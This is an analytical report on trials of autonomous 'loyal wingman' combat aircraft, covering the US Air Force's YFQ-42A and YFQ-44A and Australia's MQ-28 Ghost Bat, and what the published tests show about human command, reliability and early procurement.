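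The center of gravity is the point where the aircraft would balance. The farther back it is, the more strongly the nose reacts to a given movement of the control surfaces. If the true center of gravity is well behind the calculated one, the autopilot will apply too much control at takeoff, and the nose may rise so steeply that the wing stalls. If it is well ahead of the calculated one, the nose may not rise enough. General Atomics did not say in its announcement which way the figures were wrong or how the error arose.

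Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the fault was in the flight autonomy, not the separate mission software. An aircraft that miscalculates its own balance may crash however clear the pilot's order is and however well the mission software interprets it. The crash and the safe flights since May are therefore both poor evidence of how well human command works.

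The crash is relevant to how takeoffs are supervised. A pilot on board might have felt the nose move wrongly and corrected it, but someone watching a screen on the ground can't feel that movement and, so close to the runway, has perhaps a second or two to react. Fighter pilots also need to know how often an expected wingman will fail to arrive.

Air forces usually measure accidents per 100,000 flight hours, but the published accounts of the crash don't include how many hours the YFQ-42As had flown. If they had flown 500 hours, for example, one loss would be a rate of 200 per 100,000 hours. But a single accident is so little evidence that the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 1,100.

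### Operators take over at Edwards and Creech

The Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics for CCAs, was running its first exercise with one in the same week as the crash. The unit began work in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*, but the Air Force didn't formally establish it until June 2025.

The exercise took place at Edwards Air Force Base between April 5 and 12. Anduril flew a YFQ-44A to the base from its own test site, and the unit operated it daily from a mock forward base without the equipment of a permanent one. The YFQ-42A was grounded and did not take part. Airmen used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and takeoff, and send the aircraft new orders in flight. They also practiced loading and unloading weapons, and the aircraft flew with inert missiles under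 its wings.

Jensen, the unit's commander, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that every sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" in control. This is an advance on the earlier flights because the engineers who build a system know its quirks and work around them without noticing, while an operator has only the training and the display. Still, members of an experimental unit work with the aircraft far more closely than most squadrons will.

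The trial was mainly about logistics. Anduril said that "a handful" of maintainers with a few days' training kept the aircraft flying, far fewer than a traditional drone needs. An Air Force photograph shows Anduril technicians working on the aircraft beside the airmen, so the unit had some help from the company. The official account doesn't give the number of sorties, the time between landing and the next takeoff, or the number of orders the aircraft carried out wrongly. The evidence suggests that trained airmen can run a YFQ-44A from a laptop, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably.

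The second exercise, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from July 20 to 24, was larger. Citing an Air Force statement, Rogoway and Altman (2026) reported in *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* that both designs took part and that military operators led the work on the ground and in the air. Observers from the Royal Netherlands Air Force attended. The exercise practiced Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan to spread its aircraft over many small bases so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in one missile attack.

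Anduril later said that airmen at several locations gave its YFQ-44A tasks at different stages of a mission and that the aircraft flew more than once on several days, Air Data News reported. Airmen also directly supervised autonomous missions each day, which they had not done at Edwards. If control passed from one location to another in flight, the exercise would also have tested handovers. The published accounts don't describe how the sites divided control or whether any transfer failed.

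The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* says the sorties demonstrated "reliability and extended range". The Air Force did not give any distances or say how many sorties were planned and how many were flown, so readers cannot calculate the completion rate or judge whether it is high enough.

It also said that the CCAs "integrated with manned platforms in the local airspace", which could mean anything from attacking together to keeping a safe distance apart. The Air Force did not name the crewed fighters involved, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026). No fighter pilot had yet directed a CCA, so operators on the ground were in command.

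Staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the service's independent tester, watched the exercise. The center normally tests near-production aircraft on set missions late in development and reports whether they are fit for combat. Its commander, Brig. Gen. Jesse Friedel, said exercises like the one at Creech would let his teams gather evidence for decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

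Early evidence is useful because a confusing display costs less to fix before hundreds of aircraft are in service. But observers at someone else's exercise have less control over what the crews try. The unit went to Creech to develop tactics, and exercises of that kind have no pass-or-fail standard.

### Two missiles and two digital targets

The first missile launch came between the two exercises, apparently on July 10, 2026, the date of an official photograph of the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). The Air Force announced the launch five days later. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes an account of it from Mark Shushnar, the Anduril executive in charge of the company's combat aircraft. He said that the aircraft took off from Edwards, Anduril's Lattice software received a target's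 track, and an operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target, after which it fired an AIM-120.

An Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times that the target was digital and the missile was inert (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). An inert missile normally has no explosive warhead, though this one's rocket motor evidently worked. Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile left the aircraft and "was tracking the target" (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). He declined to give more details, citing security.

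The engagement chain makes it easier to see how much of an attack the launch covered.

| Step | What the July launch tested | What a digital target leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The software accepted a track that testers had created. | Detecting a real aircraft among clutter. |
| Fix | Very little, since the testers knew what the target was. | Working out whether a contact is hostile. |
| Track | The software used the simulated track to set up the shot. | Following an aircraft that turns, jams or drops decoys. |
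| Target | An operator ordered the attack. | Choosing between contacts, some of them friendly or civil. |
| Engage | A real missile left the aircraft and flew. | Homing in on a real aircraft with the missile's own radar. |
| Assess | Computers could compare the missile's path with the simulated one. | Confirming damage, or noticing a miss. |

The launch mostly provided evidence about the fifth step. Air flowing around an aircraft can push a missile back into it after release, so testers must first check that the missile separates cleanly in any new combination of aircraft and missile. The aircraft must also adjust to the lost weight. Releasing a 160-kilogram missile two meters from the centerline leaves an unbalanced rolling torque of about 3,100 newton-meters, which the flight autonomy must correct immediately. Weight and balance were also behind the April crash, although that crash involved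 the other design.

The launch was also the first time in the program that an operator's order fired a real missile, as earlier checks had used simulated releases. Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, said it let the Air Force check its digital models against "actual data". This is probably the best argument for the test, because if the models predict the missile's behavior well, engineers can simulate thousands of other launches at altitudes and speeds they will never be able to afford to test.

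Wilsbach's remark is harder to interpret. The launching side can send an AIM-120 corrections until the missile switches on its own radar near the end of its flight. The missile could have followed corrections for a simulated target as it would for a real one, which is most likely what Wilsbach meant. But a radar needs something to reflect its signal, so the final part of the flight can't have matched combat unless testers also fed the missile simulated echoes.

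Engineers can still score a shot at a digital target by its miss distance, the shortest distance between the missile and the simulated target. Instruments record the missile's position at each moment, and the simulation contains the target's. Engineers know roughly how close an AIM-120 has to pass to destroy an aircraft, but the Air Force released no miss distance.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November 2026, also over the Mojave Desert and at a digital target. The test was based at the Navy's weapons station at China Lake, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The YFQ-42A dropped the missile from an internal bay, whereas the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under its wings. The bay doors have to open into air moving at hundreds of kilometers an hour, and the missile has to pass through the disturbed flow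 below. But carrying missiles internally makes the aircraft harder to detect by radar, which Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, considers a major selling point.

The November launch added little evidence about human command, because accounts of it don't describe what the operator saw or decided. Two launches are too few to estimate reliability. Even if both designs were identical, two successes in two attempts would be compatible with a system that fails about 78 percent of the time.

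Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's Ghost Bat, which are similar aircraft, had already fired at physical targets in December 2025. The US Air Force could reasonably start without a target drone, which is expensive and isn't needed to test whether a weapon releases cleanly. It has described the work as a step-by-step progression, and shots at physical targets would be a natural next step. To test the operator, however, it would have to present several contacts without revealing beforehand which were hostile.

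### Flying beside crewed fighters

In September 2026 both manufacturers disclosed flights with crewed fighters. General Atomics released a picture of its FQ-42A in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described real teaming trials as still "on the horizon". According to a Taiwanese report, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026), Anduril showed its own aircraft with F-35s, whose pilots gave it no orders in flight.

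Formation flight is still worth testing by itself. A fighter in a level turn at five times the force of gravity moves about 24 meters off its previous path in the first second and 96 meters in two. A wingman that receives the fighter's position by radio once a second could therefore be 24 meters off by the next update, so close formations need faster updates or sensors that track the fighter directly. The human pilot also has to get used to flying close to an uncrewed aircraft.

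Pictures of a formation don't show how much of this the flights tested. The Air Force and the companies did not release the distances between the aircraft, and the drone may have followed a preplanned route while the fighter pilots kept clear of it.

An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A during the October flight. The test team included the 412th Test Wing, which does developmental testing at Edwards, and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron from Nellis, which tests equipment from the point of view of combat units. Including both suggests that the Air Force wanted to know whether the controls worked and whether fighter crews would find them useful. It has not published the crews' opinions.

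### Emerald Flag

Aircraft for the largest trial so far had only begun to assemble at the start of December 2026. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise that the 96th Test Wing at nearby Eglin has led since 2020. The exercise typically focuses on the networks that connect aircraft, command posts and other units. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the distance at roughly 1,785 miles, or about 2,870 kilometers. The drones cannot refuel in the air, and crewed aircraft almost certainly accompanied them to satisfy civil aviation rules.

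Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, explained the plan in September. The CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive mission against enemy air power, and would go through the whole engagement chain live for the first time. Bartlett expected the CCAs' part to be small. He hoped crews would come to trust the aircraft. He also listed basic technical questions, such as whether the button a pilot presses to mark a target works.

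His questions suggest how early this stage is. The Air Force had ordered the aircraft into production almost six months before, but one of its own officers was still asking whether the button would work. The questions are sensible because a button that works in a laboratory may fail in a network that dozens of aircraft are using at once, and an exercise with many participants is a good place to find out.

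The Air Force had published no results by December 5. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it would "provide limited details" afterward and would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand. Keeping the goals secret makes a later announcement of success hard to assess, because officials can choose afterward which results to call important. If the Air Force had said in advance that, for example, nine orders in ten should lead to the right maneuver within ten seconds, outsiders could compare the result with that goal. Secrecy about tactics is more understandable, since an enemy would study them.

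### Buying before the tests are finished

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs on June 17, 2026. Officials had promised a decision by the end of September, but the service said it could act months early because both aircraft had met its requirements and were ready for full-scale manufacturing, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*.

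At that point the YFQ-42A had been flying again for less than a month. Neither aircraft had fired a missile or taken orders from a fighter pilot. The unit that develops tactics for them had held one exercise, with one of the two designs.

In June, the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, spoke of a fleet of more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade. By mid-September, the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). In the three months between, the public learned of one missile launch at a digital target and the exercise at Creech.

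The program's total cost is not public. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said in June that each CCA costs a third as much as an F-35A, which averages about $83 million. At that price, one CCA would cost about $28 million and 500 would cost about $14 billion, not counting weapons, spare parts and staff. The fiscal 2027 budget request included $996.5 million to start buying the aircraft and roughly $1.4 billion to continue developing them.

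Supporters of early buying argue that waiting is also risky. After the exercise at Edwards, Helfrich said that "an 85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" is better than a perfect one that never arrives. The Air Force expects that a war with China would require far more aircraft than it has, and further testing would not help if the war began before the new aircraft were in service.

Some features of the program make this argument stronger than it would be for a crewed fighter. A crash doesn't kill a pilot. Helfrich described the loss in April as "failing forward", meaning the program had taken a risk, learned from it and carried on. The Air Force buys the mission software separately, so it can buy the aircraft now and improve the tactics later. Two designs are in production, so a fault in one doesn't stop the whole program. The YFQ-44A was flying at Edwards the same week the YFQ-42A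 crashed. More aircraft also mean more flights, which produce more data.

Most of the evidence against buying early comes from other weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). It found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered one of the Pentagon's fast-track procedures between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. Of eight programs still on that track, seven had technology that needed more work. GAO also found that some programs finished the fast track without anything they could give to troops. It recommended that such programs begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

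GAO did not assess CCA individually, so its findings about similar programs suggest risks for CCA but don't establish that it has the same problems. GAO criticizes the Pentagon's "slow, linear" approach and favors delivering a simple first version and then improving it, which is close to how the Air Force describes CCA. The two therefore disagree over how much has to work before the first version goes into production. Both CCA designs have flown and have now released a missile, but it is far less clear whether a crew can use them in combat.

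In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether the Air Force had planned adequately for testing and using CCAs in large numbers, and for storing and moving hundreds of them. The four drones at Emerald Flag make up less than 1 percent of the planned fleet. Congress has also been arguing over funding. A defense bill that the House passed would cut nearly $137 million from CCA research and development, MeriTalk reported, while the White House wants to begin buying the aircraft.

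The risk of buying aircraft before testing ends depends on what later tests find. The software fix after the April crash took about six weeks, and engineers could copy it to every aircraft. But mechanics would have to repair a weak wing by hand on each aircraft, and repairing 150 aircraft would cost far more than repairing five.

The House Armed Services Committee said in May that future CCAs might need enough range to fly themselves overseas from the United States. Wilsbach answered that the drones could "hop" from base to base and that their range would be enough. The flight to Florida, about 2,870 kilometers, gives his claim some support, but the first hop across the Pacific, from California to Hawaii, is roughly 1,000 kilometers longer. The length of the Florida flight doesn't show how much fuel the drones had left, so Wilsbach could well be right.

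The size of the fleet also depends on the assumption that each fighter pilot can direct two CCAs. The Air Force once used a planning figure of 1,000 CCAs, based on two for each of 500 advanced fighters. At that ratio, 500 CCAs would need 250 fighters. In the only published flight in which a fighter pilot directed a CCA, the pilot had one drone. Four are available for Emerald Flag, but the Air Force has not said how many each pilot will direct.

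## What have Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat trials shown?

In the best-documented Australian trials, the person in command sat at a console in an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft and did not have to fly anything. In one of these trials, in December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a real target drone. A year later, the US Air Force's two CCA designs had fired only at digital targets. Boeing, which makes the Ghost Bat, and the Australian government, which is buying it, supplied most of the public information about these trials.

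### Capability Demonstration 2025

Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) ran a series of trials in 2025 under the name Capability Demonstration 2025. Kadidal, in *Boeing completes MQ-28 capability demonstrations*, reports that they covered five requirements:

- carrying out missions with the aircraft's own autonomous behaviors
- flying several MQ-28s together to provide "combat mass"
- deploying to a remote airbase, to see how the aircraft coped with unfamiliar surroundings
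- teaming with an E-7A
- combining data from several MQ-28s and sending the result to a crewed aircraft.

Combining data matters because some sensors give only part of a target's position. The infrared sensor that some MQ-28s carry in the nose measures the direction of a distant aircraft well but not its range. Two drones in different places can work out the range from the angle between their lines of sight to the aircraft. If the drones are 10 kilometers apart and the lines meet at 10 degrees, the aircraft is about 57 kilometers away. An error of a tenth of a degree in that angle changes the result by roughly 600 meters. Boeing has not said which sensors it used for this part of the trials or how accurate the combined tracks were.

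Boeing framed the trials around the first four steps of the engagement chain (find, fix, track and target), with weapon firing left for later. The MQ-28 would help with these steps and so reduce the risk to crewed aircraft. Boeing did not explain how much of the "target" step the software was supposed to do.

At the Woomera test range in South Australia, Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, said the aircraft had finished its trials in July, four and a half months early, "passing all its tests". The Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025) also gives figures from Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the RAAF. By September the MQ-28s had flown more than 130 sorties and 150 hours, or a little over an hour per sortie. Engineers had also run more than 20,000 hours of tests on a "digital twin", a simulation matched to the real aircraft.

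That is about 130 simulated hours for every hour in the air, so much of the testing depended on the quality of the simulation. The claim that the aircraft passed everything is hard to judge because the government did not publish the pass marks. The early finish could mean that the program was well run or that the schedule was generous.

### One operator and three aircraft

In the best-known flight of the series, which Boeing (2025) announced on June 16, one operator aboard an airborne E-7A was in charge of two real MQ-28s and a third, digital one during a mission against an airborne target. The real MQ-28s acted as wingmen, flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) describes the flight similarly, and neither account specifies whether the target was a real aircraft.

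Adding a simulated drone is an inexpensive way to increase an operator's workload. Its symbol can look exactly like a real aircraft's on a screen, and the operator has to give it orders and watch its fuel. But an operator with three aircraft would be busiest when something went wrong, such as a drone losing its link behind a hill or developing an engine problem, and a simulated drone has only the faults that someone has programmed into the scenario.

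Boeing Defence Australia wrote the software with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the US Air Force's research laboratory. Glen Ferguson, who runs the MQ-28 program at Boeing, called the flight a "critical first step" toward building partners' software and communications into the E-7A. This suggests the controls were still an addition to the E-7A's normal equipment.

Two pilots fly the E-7A, a converted Boeing 737, so the operator on the June flight could in principle give the drones full attention. The flight is decent evidence that one person in that position can direct two MQ-28s at once, but much weaker evidence that a fighter pilot could. Boeing also did not report how many orders the operator gave, whether any went wrong, or whether directing three aircraft was noticeably harder than directing one.

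### The missile shot of December 8

The MQ-28 fired its first missile at Woomera on December 8, 2025, during an exercise called Trial Kareela 25-4. The fullest account is from Boeing (2025):

1. The MQ-28, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places.
2. An operator in the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, which meant responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement.
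3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target.
4. The three aircraft shared the targeting data.
5. The MQ-28 adjusted its position.
6. The E-7A authorized the MQ-28 to engage.
7. The MQ-28 fired an AIM-120, which destroyed the target.

Chappell described the same sequence a day later in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). He said the custodian in the E-7A gave the MQ-28 the authority "to deploy, engage and fire". The target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet drone that Boeing called "fighter-class".

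The operator took custodianship of the MQ-28 only once it was airborne, so someone else, presumably a ground crew, was responsible for it at takeoff. The trial therefore seems to have included a handover in flight, but neither Boeing nor the government explained how it worked.

Sharing the data was probably the hardest technical part. A fighter measures a target's position relative to itself, so a small error in direction becomes a large error in position at long range. If the fighter's radar is half a degree off and the target is 60 kilometers away, the reported position is wrong by about 520 meters. Delay adds to the error, because a target flying at 250 meters per second moves 500 meters in two seconds, although software can predict most of that movement if the target flies straight. The AIM-120 only has to get close enough for its own radar to find the target, and the hit suggests that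 the combined errors were small enough on this occasion.

The MQ-28 probably adjusted its position because a missile's range depends heavily on where it is fired from. Suppose a missile averages 900 meters per second for 40 seconds, and its target flies at 250 meters per second. If the target is flying straight toward the missile, the two together cover 46 kilometers in that time, so the shooter can fire from that far away. If the target is flying directly away, the missile gains only 650 meters each second, so the shooter has to be within 26 kilometers. Software can calculate such positions faster than a pilot. In Boeing's account, the MQ-28 moved before the operator gave permission to fire, so the operator was approving a shot that the software had already prepared.

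It is less clear what the MQ-28 could detect with its own sensors. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* notes that photographs of the trial show no infrared sensor on the nose, though the aircraft had a large radome, a cover that can house a radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* reports that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could find and track the target on its own. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) concludes that the MQ-28 apparently served as a remote launcher for a missile that relied on the other aircraft's data.

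If so, the team divided the work almost the opposite way from Capability Demonstration 2025, where Boeing wanted the drones to help find and track targets so that crews could stay farther back. In December a crewed fighter found and tracked the target, and the drone fired the missile. A Super Hornet can carry AIM-120s and could have fired one itself. It was also flying beside the drone, so its crew would have been in as much danger as the drone if the target had been able to shoot back. There may have been good safety reasons to keep a crewed aircraft close for a first shot, but this trial did not show a drone fighting ahead of crewed aircraft.

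Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, who commands the RAAF detachment for experimental operations, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the team went from the idea of a weapon shot to the shot itself in nine months. Boeing said it developed and tested the equipment and software in under eight months, though it may have counted from a later date. Ground crews needed a new way to load the missile because the MQ-28 sits much lower than a Super Hornet, and they had to run through the checks without a pilot in a cockpit.

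### Four commands

FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that the shot took four human commands. Public statements from Boeing and the Australian government do not list them. Three could be those in Chappell's phrase "deploy, engage and fire", and the fourth could be the order to join the Super Hornet or to accept the E-7A's control, but this is a guess.

A low number of commands means that nobody was steering the MQ-28 by hand, which would have taken thousands of small inputs, but it's a poor measure of how much work the operator did. Pressing a button marked "engage" might start ten actions in the software, while another interface might require a command for each. The count may also leave out the Super Hornet crew, who identified the target, and anything the crews said to each other by radio. An operator who gives four commands in 20 minutes may watch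 the screen closely between them or may not be paying attention.

Boeing called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement" even though a person authorized it. As the Australians describe it, the engagement had a human in the loop. That term requires the software to block any shot a human hasn't approved. Public accounts show that the operator approved this shot, but not that the software would have blocked it otherwise.

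### Why command from a radar aircraft?

Most air forces expect fighter pilots, rather than an operator aboard an aircraft like the E-7A, to direct their loyal wingmen, a difference Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in December. The E-7A's wide radar picture may let its operator notice that a suspicious contact took off from a civil airport, or that a friendly aircraft is about to cross the missile's path. The crew who identified the target and the person who authorized the shot were also in different aircraft, which gives one more chance to catch a mistaken identification.

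It also adds radio links that can fail. The Super Hornet's data had to reach the E-7A, and the authorization had to reach the MQ-28. If each link works 95 percent of the time and they fail independently, both work about 90 percent of the time. An enemy who jams one would probably try to jam the other, so the figure in a war could be much lower. The RAAF has only six E-7As, and they already provide radar surveillance for other forces. If Ghost Bats could fight only under an E-7A's control, the number of E-7As in the air would limit how many places they could fight in.

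Australia plans for a fighter crew to take over when no E-7A is available. Conroy describes the Ghost Bat as turning "a single fighter into a combat team". However, the public accounts of the Australian trials do not include a fighter crew giving orders to an MQ-28. In December, the Super Hornet supplied data and flew alongside the MQ-28.

### Valiant Shield

In June 2026, the MQ-28 came closer to being paired with a fighter at Valiant Shield, a large exercise that US forces hold every two years in the western Pacific. Boeing sent an MQ-28 to the Mariana Islands to support the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit. Boeing (2026) called the MQ-28 the first CCA in a multinational joint exercise and said the crewed aircraft taking part included the F-35A, F-35B and F-15EX.

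US Pacific Air Forces released photographs of the MQ-28 flying beside an F-15EX from a test squadron. The F-15EX has a second seat, so a crew member other than the pilot could direct the drone. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, says it is unclear whether anyone aboard did, but notes that American fighters have controlled drones in other tests. The squadron also tried out a temporary refueling and rearming site with the drone.

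Steve Parker, the head of Boeing's defense business, said of the MQ-28 that the company had "proven that it's combat capable". The Valiant Shield exercise added little support for that claim. Boeing said the exercise provided lessons on deploying and maintaining the aircraft, which is plausible for a drone working from a Pacific island with a foreign air force. But Boeing did not say how many sorties the MQ-28 flew, give an example of an order given to it, or describe what it contributed to a mission.

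### A bomb authorized from the ground

On December 1, 2026, Boeing announced that an MQ-28 had released its first bomb, at the US Navy's Point Mugu range off California, but did not give the date of the flight. D'Urso (2026), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time*, notes that Boeing had reported three flights at Point Mugu in May and mentioned three again in December, so the drop could have happened months before the announcement.

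The bomb was an inert GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb, which unfolds wings after release and glides to a set of coordinates. The MQ-28 took off and flew by itself, then maneuvered to a release point that kept it away from simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground station authorized the release, according to the company's statement in Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026).

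Choosing that point is mostly geometry. A bomb that glides seven meters forward for every meter it falls can travel about 70 kilometers from a height of 10,000 meters. If an air-defense missile near the target can reach 40 kilometers, the drone should release the bomb between 40 and 70 kilometers out. A headwind of 20 meters per second would narrow that range by shortening the roughly five-minute glide by around 6 kilometers. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that Boeing has not disclosed the type of target or the conditions of the release, so outsiders can't tell how difficult the MQ-28's calculation was.

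The drop was a simpler test of human command than the missile shot. An employee of the manufacturer authorized the weapon from the ground, and a Super Hornet accompanied the MQ-28 as a safety chase plane. The target was at a designated location on the ground. An operator can check fixed coordinates for as long as the fuel lasts, whereas an E-7A operator may have less than a minute to judge an approaching aircraft. The drop mainly showed that engineers could fit a second type of weapon to the MQ-28 within a year of the first.

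Colin Miller, who runs Boeing's advanced research division, said the test showed that such aircraft can adapt "while keeping humans firmly in control". A person did approve the release, but the test did not show whether that person could have caught a mistake. Finding out would require giving operators some wrong coordinates and counting how many they reject.

### How far one shot goes

The December 2025 shot is the program's strongest evidence because the missile had to find a real aircraft and the result was clear, but a single success is little evidence of reliability.

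The target was also cooperative. Testers launched the Phoenix themselves and knew where to look for it. The published accounts mention no jamming, decoys, second aircraft that might have been friendly, or opponent trying to shoot down the MQ-28. Amy List, who heads Boeing Defence Australia, called the scenario "representative of a real-world mission", and Chappell called it a "full combat replication test". The sequence of steps was realistic, and a first shot on a safe range could not realistically include a real enemy. But the Super Hornet crew did not have to work out whether the target was hostile, which could be the hardest part in a war.

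Much Australian commentary has been about what the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) should buy next. *RAAF ambitions* (Sweetman, 2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports a senior officer's view that a missile shot would be only the start of a new phase. The officer's possible purchases included a new combat aircraft with a heavy payload and long range. An article on an RAAF website supports the Ghost Bat but calls versions with more range and better performance "essential". Both articles suggest that even supporters of the program see the present aircraft as a step toward more capable ones.

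In August 2026 the British defense think tank RUSI published a more basic criticism, in a comment it had given to the *Financial Times*. According to RUSI's *From ‘Top Gun’ to Ghost Bats* (2026), most configurations produce a "less effective force mix" than spending the same money and people on extra weapons and decoys for the piloted jets. The missile shot showed that a Ghost Bat can fire an AIM-120, but it didn't show whether a Super Hornet with better decoys and more missiles would have been a better purchase.

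The Australian officials Chappell and Conroy had already argued for the aircraft. Chappell said it would add numbers, make crewed aircraft more lethal and help them survive, while Conroy relied more on price. The goal is for each Ghost Bat to cost a tenth as much as a crewed combat aircraft, which Conroy said depends on larger orders, including from abroad. At that price, three would cost 30 percent as much as one fighter. At a third of a fighter's price, the American estimate for a CCA, three would cost as much as an extra fighter, and RUSI's objection would be much harder to dismiss.

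A reporter at Woomera asked Conroy, the minister, how he could call the Ghost Bat the world's best without knowing what the combat drones China had paraded days earlier could do. Conroy said he was confident and mentioned regular talks with allies, but he did not compare the aircraft. Chappell said he had not been offered briefings on the foreign aircraft.

Another reporter pointed out that Australia had settled on the design in 2017, while the US Air Force had changed its mind several times about what it wanted. The reporter asked how the government knew that the size and speed were right. Conroy answered that crews could change the payload. Chappell added that the aircraft's performance suited the fighters it would fly with and that its software would work with allied systems. Changing the payload is an advantage, but a new sensor in the nose does not increase the aircraft's range. Nine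 months later, Boeing revealed a version with larger wings.

### Eighteen aircraft

Australia has contracted for 18 MQ-28s in three versions, which Boeing calls blocks.

| Version | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 8 | Prototypes for testing |
| Block 2 | 9 | First operational aircraft |
| Block 3 | 1 | Prototype of a larger version with internal weapons bays |

The government ordered three of the Block 2 aircraft as part of a A$400 million investment in 2024. It announced the other six, along with the Block 3 prototype, the day after the missile shot. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) puts the later investment at about A$1.4 billion. Earlier spending had reached A$1 billion, so the total is roughly A$2.4 billion. This also pays for development, sensors, control systems and buildings, so dividing it by 18 would give a misleading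 price per aircraft.

Conroy wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. At three each, the nine Block 2s would be enough for three fighters, and the RAAF's 24 Super Hornets alone would need 72. Boeing expects the operational version to be flying for the air force by 2028, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Touts MQ-28 Maturity As CCA Market Develops*.

The pace of flying has been modest for an aircraft so close to service. *ILA 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the first two versions had flown more than 150 test sorties in Australia and the United States by June 2026. The figure the previous September was more than 130. Both numbers are minimums, but if they are near the true totals, the fleet flew only about 20 sorties in nine months. Some of those were demanding, including the missile shot, but 20 flights allow few repeats of a test to see how often it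 works.

Boeing and the German company Rheinmetall presented Block 3 at the Berlin air show in June 2026 and are offering it to Germany. *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (D'Urso, 2026) describes internal weapons bays and larger wings as parts of the aircraft's planned development. According to Newdick and Rogoway, the wings are about 25 percent larger, there is more room for fuel, and the bays could hold two AIM-120s or four Small Diameter Bombs, with three more attachment points outside.

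If the 25 percent refers to wing area, a Block 3 could weigh 25 percent more than the present aircraft and still fly as slowly. The bays would hide its weapons from radar, unlike the external pylon used in both weapons tests. But engineers will have to repeat the release tests on Block 3 and update the mission autonomy software with new figures for how the aircraft turns and climbs.

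## What have the US Army's Project Convergence exercises reported?

The US Army has held six Project Convergence exercises since 2020, most recently from July 20 to 29, 2026, at Fort Irwin in California. The exercises center on the network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons, rather than on an aircraft as in the CCA and Ghost Bat trials. Their best-known result is the Army's claim that software cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

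| Exercise | Date and place | Size | What the Army mainly tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | August–September, Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona | 800+ people, about 30 technologies | Passing targets quickly from satellites and drones to Army weapons |
| 2021 | October–November, Yuma and other US bases | 100+ technologies | Doing the same with the other armed services |
| 2022 | Autumn, US West Coast and southwestern desert | Hundreds of technologies planned | Working with allies |
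| Capstone 4 | February–March 2024, California | 4,000+ people, 200+ technologies | Sharing data with allies; robots alongside infantry |
| Capstone 5 | March 2025, Fort Irwin | — | Robots and drones in an attack through obstacles |
| Capstone 6 | July 2026, Fort Irwin | About 10,000 people, 90+ technologies | Running a whole division on new command software |

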